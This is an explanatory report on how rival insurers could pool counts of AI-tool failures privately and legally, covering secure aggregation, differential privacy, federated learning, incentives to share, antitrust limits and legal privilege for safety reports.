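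The insurers could also set a fair alarm while keeping their volumes secret. Each would calculate how many failures to expect from its own mix of simple and complex claims, then send that figure through the same process as its actual count. The center would learn only the expected and actual totals.

### A trial with companies' security losses

Companies have already pooled sensitive data using a related method, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. However, anyone with the key could decrypt a single company's numbers. SCRAM, an MIT system that combines data on cyberattacks, addresses this risk by requiring every participating company to use its own key to help decrypt the result, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Its first run, in 2020, covered about 50 incidents at six or seven large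 companies (accounts differ).

Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 companies from one industry (*Mind the Gap*). Between January 2021 and June 2023, the companies reported only four incidents that each cost more than $5,000, with total losses of $580,000. That is 0.064 incidents per company per year, a rate none of them could have calculated alone.

The results also revealed more than a rate. The system counted how many losses fell into each of several ranges, and these counts showed that two companies had lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and a third between $5,000 and $50,000. From these counts and the total, Reynolds and colleagues estimated that the largest loss was about $450,000. The figures don't prove that estimate, but they do prove that one company lost at least $265,000, because the third company lost at most $50,000, which leaves at least $530,000 between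 the other two. An industry insider might well guess which company it was. The encryption worked as intended, but it could not prevent people from drawing such inferences from the results.

### Differential privacy

Withholding small counts would not fully solve this, because someone can subtract one large count from another. If the center reports 16 failures for all 50 insurers and 15 for all but the one in Vermont, the Vermont insurer had one failure. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) calls this a differencing attack.

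Differential privacy is a guarantee, obtained by adding random noise, that limits what a result reveals about any one record. For any possible result, it requires that:

*chance of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it*

The same must hold in reverse. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. For a simple count, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its center, zero, and a scale of 1 ÷ ε. When ε is 1, the noise is within 1 of zero about 63% of the time and within 3 about 95% of the time. Including or removing one bad summary then changes the chance of any published total by a factor of at most about 2.7.

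The effect on the alarm depends mainly on who adds the noise. Laplace noise of scale 1 has a variance of 2. If each of the 50 insurers adds its own, the variances add up to 100, giving a standard deviation of 10. This is much larger than the chance variation in the true count, which is about 3 in a normal year. The table shows the effect on alarms set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Who adds noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Alarm at | Chance of detecting a doubling |
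|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 16 | 84% |
| Added once to the total, scale 1 | 1.4 | 16 | 80% |
| Added once to the total, scale 5 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 36% |
| Added by each insurer, scale 1 | 10 | 27.3 | 25% |

NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* describes the same trade-off. If a central body adds the noise, the results are more accurate, but everyone must trust it with the true data. If members add their own noise, they don't have to trust anyone, but only strong patterns can be detected. Apple uses this second approach to learn which emojis are popular, and it gets useful results only for the most popular ones. The approach is therefore poorly suited to finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

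The insurers could get most of the accuracy without a trusted center by combining noise with secure aggregation. Each would add a small share of the noise to its count before masking it. One share is too little to protect an insurer's count, but the mask hides the count, and the shares add up to noise of scale 1 in the total. If some insurers secretly left out their share, the total would have less protection than promised, so the group might add a little extra noise.

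The guarantee in the second row of the table covers one bad summary, not a whole company. According to Karmitsa and colleagues, protection weakens in proportion to the number of records. For an insurer with five failures, ε is 5 instead of 1, and the factor of 2.7 becomes 148. Hiding all five to the same degree that the original setting hides one would take noise of scale 5. The chance of detecting a doubling would then fall to 36%, so the insurers would have to decide whether they mainly want to protect claimants or themselves.

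Asking more questions also weakens the guarantee. Karmitsa and colleagues compare ε to a budget, and each query about the same records uses part of it. If the insurers allowed a total of 1 and the center asked ten equally important questions, each answer would need noise of scale 10. Questions about different claims, such as a separate count of each month's new files, do not draw on the same budget. But adding up 12 monthly counts would also add up their noise, which would have a standard deviation of 4.9 in the yearly total instead of 1.4.

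### Finding cases that two companies share

The two insurers cannot tell from combined counts that two failures came from the same document, as happened with the police report about the broken traffic light. They would want to find such matches without showing each other the rest of their lists.

Deployers could exchange hashes of the report numbers, but that offers little protection. If report numbers have six digits, there are only a million possibilities, so a computer can quickly hash them all and match each exchanged hash to its report number.

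Private set intersection solves this by letting two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the others. In one common version, each insurer turns a report number into a large number h and then raises it to a secret power, a for one insurer and b for the other. They swap lists, and each applies its own power to the other's entries. The order makes no difference:

*(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a*

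A report on both lists therefore ends up as the same number, while the rest stay unreadable. (The insurers keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers.)

This method takes little computation for short lists of failures, but each insurer learns how long the other's list is and has to trust the other to enter only real cases. A dishonest insurer could add the report number of any accident and see whether it matched. The method also needs identifiers to match exactly, so if one insurer typed the report number with a hyphen and the other without, they would miss the match unless they had agreed on a format.

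### Protected hardware

None of these methods is well suited to having a language model read everyone's files. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, can in principle run almost any program on confidential data. Members send encrypted records, which the enclave decrypts and analyzes where the computer's owner cannot see them. The chip can also produce proof of which program it is running, so members can check that it returns only the totals they agreed to.

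NIST notes that enclaves can be faster than cryptography but require trust in the chip's manufacturer. That trust can be misplaced. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read data inside Intel's enclaves. The insurers would also have to check the program carefully, because an enclave will run a program even if it leaks data. The records would also leave the insurers' premises, which some of the insurers' contracts may not allow even if nobody can read the records.

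### Training a shared model on incident reports

The insurers might want to share a trained model as well as counts. For example, they all need a grader that spots omitted facts, but none has many real omissions to train it on. In federated learning, a server sends every member the same model, each member trains its copy on its own records, and the server averages the copies, giving more weight to members with more records. The process repeats for several rounds.

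Drug and device regulators have tried this with incident reports. Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, received about 5,500 reports of serious incidents with medical devices in 2023. It uses an AI tool, TRICIA, to help staff judge which are most urgent. TRICIA rates severity with about 81% accuracy, but it was trained only on Swiss reports, so other countries can't use it as it stands. Privacy and confidentiality laws often prevent regulators from sharing their reports directly.

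*Federated learning* (Horst, Loustalot and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at a 2024 meeting of regulators in Arkansas. Staff from Swissmedic, the FDA and the Danish Medicines Agency set up five clients, each with 500 reports on a different type of device. After three rounds of training, the shared model was 49.01% accurate at predicting severity, compared with 41.31% for the best model trained on a single client's reports.

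The reports were all synthetic, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trial therefore shows that agencies can run the software together, but not how well the method would work on real reports, which are messier. The validation set contained only 100 reports, so a gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The trial also didn't compare the shared model with one trained on all the reports in one place, so it cannot show whether keeping the reports separate reduced accuracy.

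Keeping reports in-house does not guarantee that they stay private. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that when a phone helps train a model to predict the next word, its update can reveal which words the owner typed. The insurers could use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server, but they would still need differential privacy to limit what people could extract from the finished model.

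### False numbers, real cases and free text

Hiding each member's number also hides any mistake in it. If one insurer types 100 instead of 1, a normal year's total of 10 becomes 109, and nobody can see which insurer made the error. The problem is worse when members train a model together. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any erroneous update, and that the server may have no data of its own for testing the result.

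Cryptography can catch the crudest errors. For example, an insurer can prove that its number is between 0 and 20 without revealing it. But no such proof can show that an insurer reporting zero failures had none. The companies in the second SCRAM study were surprised by how low the losses were. Reynolds and colleagues suggest that companies with unusually good security may have been more likely to take part. Underreporting could also explain the low losses, but the researchers could not inspect individual entries to check. The insurers could appoint an independent auditor to compare a few randomly chosen members' submissions with their records each year.

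Investigating an alarm also takes more than totals. Masked counts by file type could narrow the search, but somebody still has to read the files. The insurers should agree in advance how to respond to an alarm, such as by letting a small team bound by confidentiality read the relevant files at each company. They would then give up some secrecy only when there was an alarm to investigate.

Written accounts of what happened are the hardest material to share safely. As with pilots' reports, removing names often isn't enough. Karmitsa and colleagues recall that in 1997 the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified patients in supposedly anonymous medical records by matching their ZIP code, birth date and sex with voter rolls. A claims file has many more such clues. Anyone who read the local news could probably identify the drivers from "a collision on March 9 at a junction where the traffic light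 was broken".

Horst and colleagues note that removing such details can also obscure important risk factors. An investigator who read only that "the summary omitted a fact about road conditions" would not learn that the fact was on the second page of a scanned police report. For accounts like these, the insurers would probably have to rely on a few trusted readers and strict rules about what those readers may repeat.

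## Why competitors hold back, and what makes them share

Encryption can hide an insurer's failures from its competitors, but it doesn't give the insurer a reason to look for failures or report them. Companies have several reasons to stay silent, and a measure that removes one often leaves the others.

| Reason for silence | What one insurer fears | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A claimant's lawyer obtains its failure records | Legal protection for the analysis |
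| Regulators | An official treats its report as a confession | A recipient with no power to punish |
| Reputation | Customers or reporters learn of the failures | Anonymity, and a recipient that does not leak |
| Trade secrets | Rivals learn its instructions to the tool or its volume of claims | Sending counts instead of details |
| Antitrust law | The authorities treat the exchange as collusion | Limits on what members exchange |
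| Cost | It pays for the recording, and others get most of the benefit | Reciprocity, membership rules, subsidies or a mandate |

Secure aggregation, for example, protects trade secrets and some of a company's reputation, but it does not help with lawsuits.

### Records that can end up in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If an insurer keeps a list of omitted facts, a claimant's lawyer can ask for it and use it to argue that the insurer knew about the problem. Receiving other members' findings carries a similar risk, because an insurer that got a warning about scanned attachments and changed nothing would look worse in court than one that never got it.

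McGregor thinks this fear is growing as courts begin to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

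That may help one company fix its product, but it could make pooling harder. The privilege for legal advice covers confidential communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts, and a company usually loses it by showing those communications to outsiders. Involving lawyers doesn't guarantee protection either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the company's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank would have needed a similar report anyway, and it had given copies to regulators and about 50 employees.

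Competitors also worry that the information they share will leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, in 2003. The company said CERT had passed its findings to outsiders, including potential competitors.

### Why each insurer would rather only receive

Even with no legal risk, an insurer might prefer to let others do the work. Suppose the findings from the other 49 insurers save each member $50,000 a year by preventing bad decisions, and contributing costs a member $20,000 in staff time and legal risk. The table shows what one insurer gains or loses each year.

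| | The others share | The others stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| **This insurer shares** | $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| **This insurer stays silent** | $50,000 | $0 |

Each insurer gains $30,000 if all 50 share and nothing if none do. But whatever the others do, this insurer is $20,000 better off not sharing. Without it, the network would still have an 82% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate, compared with 84% for all 50. If half the insurers held back for the same reason, the chance would fall to 54%.

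Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms may hold back even when sharing itself costs nothing. In their model, two firms spend money to prevent security breaches, and when one shares what it learns, part of its spending protects the other too. In the simplest version:

*protection = own spending + portion the other firm shares × other firm's spending*

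Suppose two firms each want $90,000 worth of protection and share half of what they learn. Each needs to spend only $60,000, because it gets another $30,000 worth from its partner. If the first firm stops sharing, the second has to spend the full $90,000. The first firm still receives half of that, so it can cut its own spending to $45,000. Not sharing saves the first firm $15,000 and costs its partner $30,000.

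Gordon and colleagues show that when two firms can each choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an information sharing and analysis center.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic because their model includes customers. When firms share, their products become more secure and customers buy more, so sharing by one firm encourages the other to share too. The benefits are greater for larger firms and in more competitive industries. But a firm acting in its own interest would still share less than is best for society.

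Which model fits AI better depends largely on whether customers notice. A hospital choosing between AI tools might prefer a vendor that takes part in a safety network, but a driver choosing car insurance is unlikely to ask how well the insurer's software reads scanned documents. The 50 insurers are therefore probably closer to the first model.

### Rules that change the choice

Members can use reciprocity, sharing only with those who shared before. An insurer that stopped contributing would gain an extra $20,000 in the first year and then lose $30,000 in every later year. Reciprocity works only if members expect the exchange to last and can tell who has stopped contributing. Secure aggregation makes it difficult to tell who has stopped, so members would need the random audits suggested earlier.

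A membership condition works faster because an insurer that does not contribute this year gets no results this year. A mandate penalizes insurers that do not contribute. The next table shows one insurer's yearly payoff under each rule, in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Shares, others share | Silent, others share | Shares, others silent | Silent, others silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
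| Only contributors get results | 30 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Expected fine of 25 for silence | 30 | 25 | −20 | −25 |

With the membership condition, sharing pays once enough others share, but no insurer wants to go first. If each additional contributor adds the same value, about $1,000 a year, an insurer gains by joining only when at least 20 others have joined. The founders could therefore sign an agreement that takes effect only when 21 insurers have signed.

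With the fine, sharing is the better choice whatever the others do. But the expected fine depends on the chance of getting caught. If a regulator catches one silent insurer in ten, the fine must exceed $200,000 to outweigh the $20,000 cost of sharing. A mandate can also produce reports that meet the legal minimum but explain very little.

Legal protection lowers the cost of contributing. If lawsuits account for $15,000 of the $20,000, a law that removed this risk would reduce the number of other members needed from 20 to 5. Members would still be tempted to stay silent, because doing so would save them $5,000. The pilots' penalty waiver goes further because only those who report receive its benefit.

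Gordon and colleagues propose a more elaborate solution. The organizer would charge each firm for the losses its partner suffers, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both shared fully and spent the best amount on security. A firm that withheld a useful warning would pay for the losses that resulted. But the organizer would have to know how vulnerable each firm was and verify its losses. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies for sharing, government-subsidized insurance and regulation, and warn that a badly designed scheme could encourage breaches.

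### What rivals may tell each other

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors can violate it by exchanging information even if they never agree on prices. Rivals that can see one another's recent prices or output can raise prices together without discussing it.

The leading recent case concerns Agri Stats, which collected prices, output and costs from competing meat processors and sent them detailed comparisons. The Justice Department alleged that processors used these reports to raise prices and coordinate production, while restaurants and grocery stores could not get them. Agri Stats argued that its reports resembled ordinary benchmarking studies, which can make companies more efficient. The two sides announced a proposed settlement in May 2026, just before the trial.

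The settlement described in WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) would require Agri Stats to stop issuing its sales reports and bar it from naming or ranking processors in the others. The data in those other reports would have to be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for data used in production decisions. Some reports would need data from at least three processors (Farm Policy News, *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing*, 2026), the same minimum that PARTS uses.

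Each restriction removes a way for competitors to coordinate. Old data are of little use for setting next week's price. Totals do not show which company undercut the others. A neutral intermediary keeps the raw figures away from rivals' sales staff. For many years US authorities had a "safety zone" for health care surveys that required all three: a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic covered at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it.

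The authorities withdrew that safety zone in 2023 and their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now argues, in two court filings, that using an intermediary, aggregating the data or sharing only old data does not by itself make an exchange lawful. Legality depends on whether the exchange as a whole is likely to harm competition.

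The insurers' count of omitted facts should be much safer to share than meat prices, because it would not help anyone set a premium. Their claims volumes, payouts and plans for new products are more sensitive. They could share a warning about the tool immediately but delay or withhold the volumes behind it. Each insurer should also decide separately whether to keep using the tool, because an agreement to drop it could look like a boycott. US insurers have a partial antitrust exemption for the business of insurance, but it may not cover sharing data about faulty software.

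The membership condition creates a more difficult problem. It is a good way to prevent free riding, but the Justice Department alleged that a similar "give-to-get" rule at Agri Stats added to the harm by keeping information from buyers. The settlement would make most of the company's reports available to any interested US meat buyer. The insurers could publish their pooled failure rates and reserve for contributors information that is less useful to outsiders, such as how each insurer's own rate compares with the average. That would weaken the incentive to join but make the network easier to defend.

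### The authorities' current position

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on new guidelines, including on information and data sharing. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until they finish, companies have old court decisions, recent settlements and the 2014 statement on cyber threats to go by.

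A separate argument about slowing AI development has made the subject more contentious. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulations at once, adding that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). A lawsuit filed that month accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to a slowdown (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

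Pooling failure counts should be far easier to justify under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down, because it only adds to what companies know and doesn't limit what they sell. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. A top US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about such projects before deciding whether they are a problem.

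The insurers could describe their network to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A favorable letter would not stop private lawsuits, but it would probably reassure the members' lawyers.

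The European Union has no general exemption for safety cooperation either. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies have to judge their own plans, considering how sensitive, recent and detailed the information is. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks that had shared planned lending terms, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exchange can break the law without proof that it affected prices. European insurers had an exemption for pooling statistics on risks until 2017, when the Commission let it expire. The EU's antitrust chief has also suggested that competition makes AI safer, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. None of this rules out a network that shares only combined failure counts, but European members would need to be just as careful with volumes and prices.

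### Privileged reports from hospitals

US hospitals had the same fear of lawsuits, and Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets hospitals and other health care providers send reports to a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects them from several providers and looks for common causes. The reports are privileged, so courts generally cannot admit them as evidence or order anyone to produce them. Regulators and the public normally cannot obtain them either.

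Suppose an AI tool leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's summary, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient's lawyer can obtain the medical record and question the nurse who gave the drug. If the hospital writes an analysis of why the tool failed and sends it to its patient safety organization, that analysis is privileged. Sending a copy of the medical record with it does not make the record privileged.

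The Act has exceptions, including one for criminal evidence that is not reasonably available elsewhere. It also forbids providers from punishing employees who report in good faith.

Courts have upheld the privilege most firmly for material that hospitals create voluntarily. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let a state regulator see a pharmacy chain's reports of medication errors. In 2024 a federal appeals court protected a Florida health system's quality files from a doctor suing it over employment. The lower court had ordered the health system to hand over the files because it had also used them for other purposes, but the appeals court ruled that the Act does not require the files to serve a single purpose.

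The protection is weaker when another law already requires the record. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a hospital could not withhold information that state rules required it to put in incident reports. In 2016 the court added that judges need not review a hospital's patient safety files if the hospital has met its state reporting duties elsewhere. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court let patients obtain incident reports that state law required, citing a right in the state constitution.

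A similar law for AI would have the same limit. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so the privilege probably wouldn't cover those reports, though it could cover a voluntary analysis of a fact they omit. Each new reporting duty would therefore narrow the privilege, unless lawmakers wrote the duty and the privilege together.

The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. This is the hospitals' own opinion, so it does not show how many patients avoided harm. Hospitals can already report AI failures to these organizations. A 2023 executive order called for a program with them to track clinical errors caused by AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

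### Banks that pay with their own losses

Banks solved the free-rider problem without a special privilege. In 2002 a group of them founded ORX, a nonprofit association that pools records of operational losses. These are losses, such as a fraud or a payment sent twice, that result from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

ORX members must contribute their own loss data to receive the pooled data. Every quarter, each member submits every operational loss of €20,000 or more, using common definitions for event type, line of business, dates and amount. Members also report their income by line of business, which gives analysts a rough denominator. ORX checks the data, removes the banks' names and returns the combined records. A bank that has never suffered a particular kind of large fraud can then estimate how often other banks do and how much it costs them.

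Regulation helped a great deal by giving large banks a direct financial reason to join. Banking rules agreed in 2004 required banks to use outside loss data if they wanted to calculate their own capital reserves for operational risk, and they had to record their own losses anyway. AI deployers have no comparable rule. An insurance regulator could create one by asking companies that rely on AI to show how often their tools fail and accepting a network's figures as evidence.

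The €20,000 threshold would work less well for AI. A bank usually notices when that much money is missing, but a wrongly rejected claim can look like a saving. The threshold would also exclude near misses, which cost almost nothing.

### Should the law protect candid reports?

The argument for legal protection is that without it, companies would never create many of the most useful records. If an insurer's lawyers advise against analyzing omitted facts, there is no analysis for a claimant to obtain, and nobody fixes the tool. On this view, the privilege takes little away from injured people because it mostly covers documents that companies would not otherwise write.

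In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto argues for a voluntary federal hub at NIST, similar to the one Croxton and colleagues proposed. Robusto wants confidentiality guaranteed by law, forms with as few required answers as possible, and an option for people who report incidents to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define types of AI incidents and start with voluntary reporting. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbors has a similar aim.

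The main objection is that a privilege can hide the evidence an injured person needs. For example, Insurer A rejected the driver's claim because the summary left out a broken traffic light. The driver's own file shows only that one mistake, which the insurer can call bad luck. An analysis showing that the tool often fails on scanned police reports would make a much stronger case. The public loses too, because the threat of lawsuits pushes companies to fix faults and journalists rely on court documents to report them. A company might also send embarrassing material to the network just to keep it out of court.

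The usual reply is to protect the analysis but not the underlying facts, as the 2005 Act does. The driver could still obtain the police report, the summary, the tool's logs and the decision letter. This answers only part of the objection, because the pattern may appear only in the analysis. To reconstruct it, the driver's lawyer would have to find and compare many other claimants' files, which a court might not allow.

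Lawmakers could fill that gap by attaching conditions to the protection. An insurer would have to keep its ordinary logs, notify every claimant whose decision the failure may have affected, and correct those decisions. The network would have to publish the combined failure rate for each version of the tool, so the driver could cite it without seeing any company's private analysis. The protection would not cover crimes or deliberate violations, and an insurer that kept using the tool the same way after an alarm would lose it.

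These conditions would make the protection less attractive, and some companies might not join. The 2015 cyber law protects companies that share indicators without requiring them to tell anyone harmed, but those indicators seldom prove that the sender injured a particular person. Analyses of AI failures often would prove this, so the public has good reason to ask for more in return. McGregor suggests governments begin with AI security incidents, where opposition is weaker, and broaden the scope later. That may be the easiest way to pass a law, but it would leave the insurers without protection for the failure they most need to discuss.
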